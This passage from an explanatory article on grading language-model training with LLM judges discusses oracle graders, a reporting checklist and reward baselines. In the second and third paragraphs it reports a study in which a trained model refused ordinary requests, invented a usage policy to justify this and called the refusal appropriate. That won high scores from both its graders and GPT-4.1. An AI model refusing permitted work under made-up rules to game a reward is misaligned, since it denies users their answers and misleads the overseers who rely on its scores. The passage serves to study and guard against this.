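Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Its members agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but they may share blind spots with the graders. Even the exact checker in the policy study relies on a program to recognise features in the model's text, and no human audited that program.

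A model can also learn to fool an oracle that it never trains against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the oracle and trained smaller graders to imitate its scores. On a fixed test set, graders that reasoned before scoring agreed with the oracle about as much as graders that didn't. When models trained against the graders that didn't reason, the reward rose while the oracle's score fell, which is the usual warning sign. When they trained against the reasoning graders, both the reward and the oracle's score rose.

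In the second result, the model scored well by using a trick that the researchers found only when they read the answers. It refused requests, claimed that they broke a usage policy it had invented, and then declared the refusal appropriate. The reasoning graders had learned from the oracle's written reasoning, which may be how the model came to exploit the oracle's weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Choosing an oracle from another company is therefore only a partial safeguard, and a person should still read answers from each checkpoint, especially those where both scores are high.

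### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items that studies of this kind should report. Most of them also apply to a company training one model for its own use:

| Item | For the Copernicus task |
|---|---|
| Grader details | Model version, full prompt, formula and response format |
| Evaluation grader | The oracle's model and prompt, listed separately |
| Both error rates, with an interval | Measured on the model's own answers at the start and end of training |
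| Invalid responses | Answers that the grader could not read |
| Oracle reward | Shown beside the training reward |
| Checkpoints and repeat runs | The final and best checkpoints, with the variation between runs |
| Results by category | Accuracy for each verdict and topic |
| Reference answers | How many an expert checked, and how many were wrong |

Measuring the error rates again at the end of training matters most here, because by then the model has had time to find the grader's flaws. The items on training without reference answers don't apply, and testing several model families matters more for a general claim about a method than for a single product.

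The list also includes comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on random rewards as conflicting. In the logic experiment with Lean proofs, random rewards produced most of the gain that came from rewarding the answer and layout. For Copernicus, the designer could train one copy of the model with a reward only for valid JSON, to measure how much it improves without any grading of verdicts or explanations.
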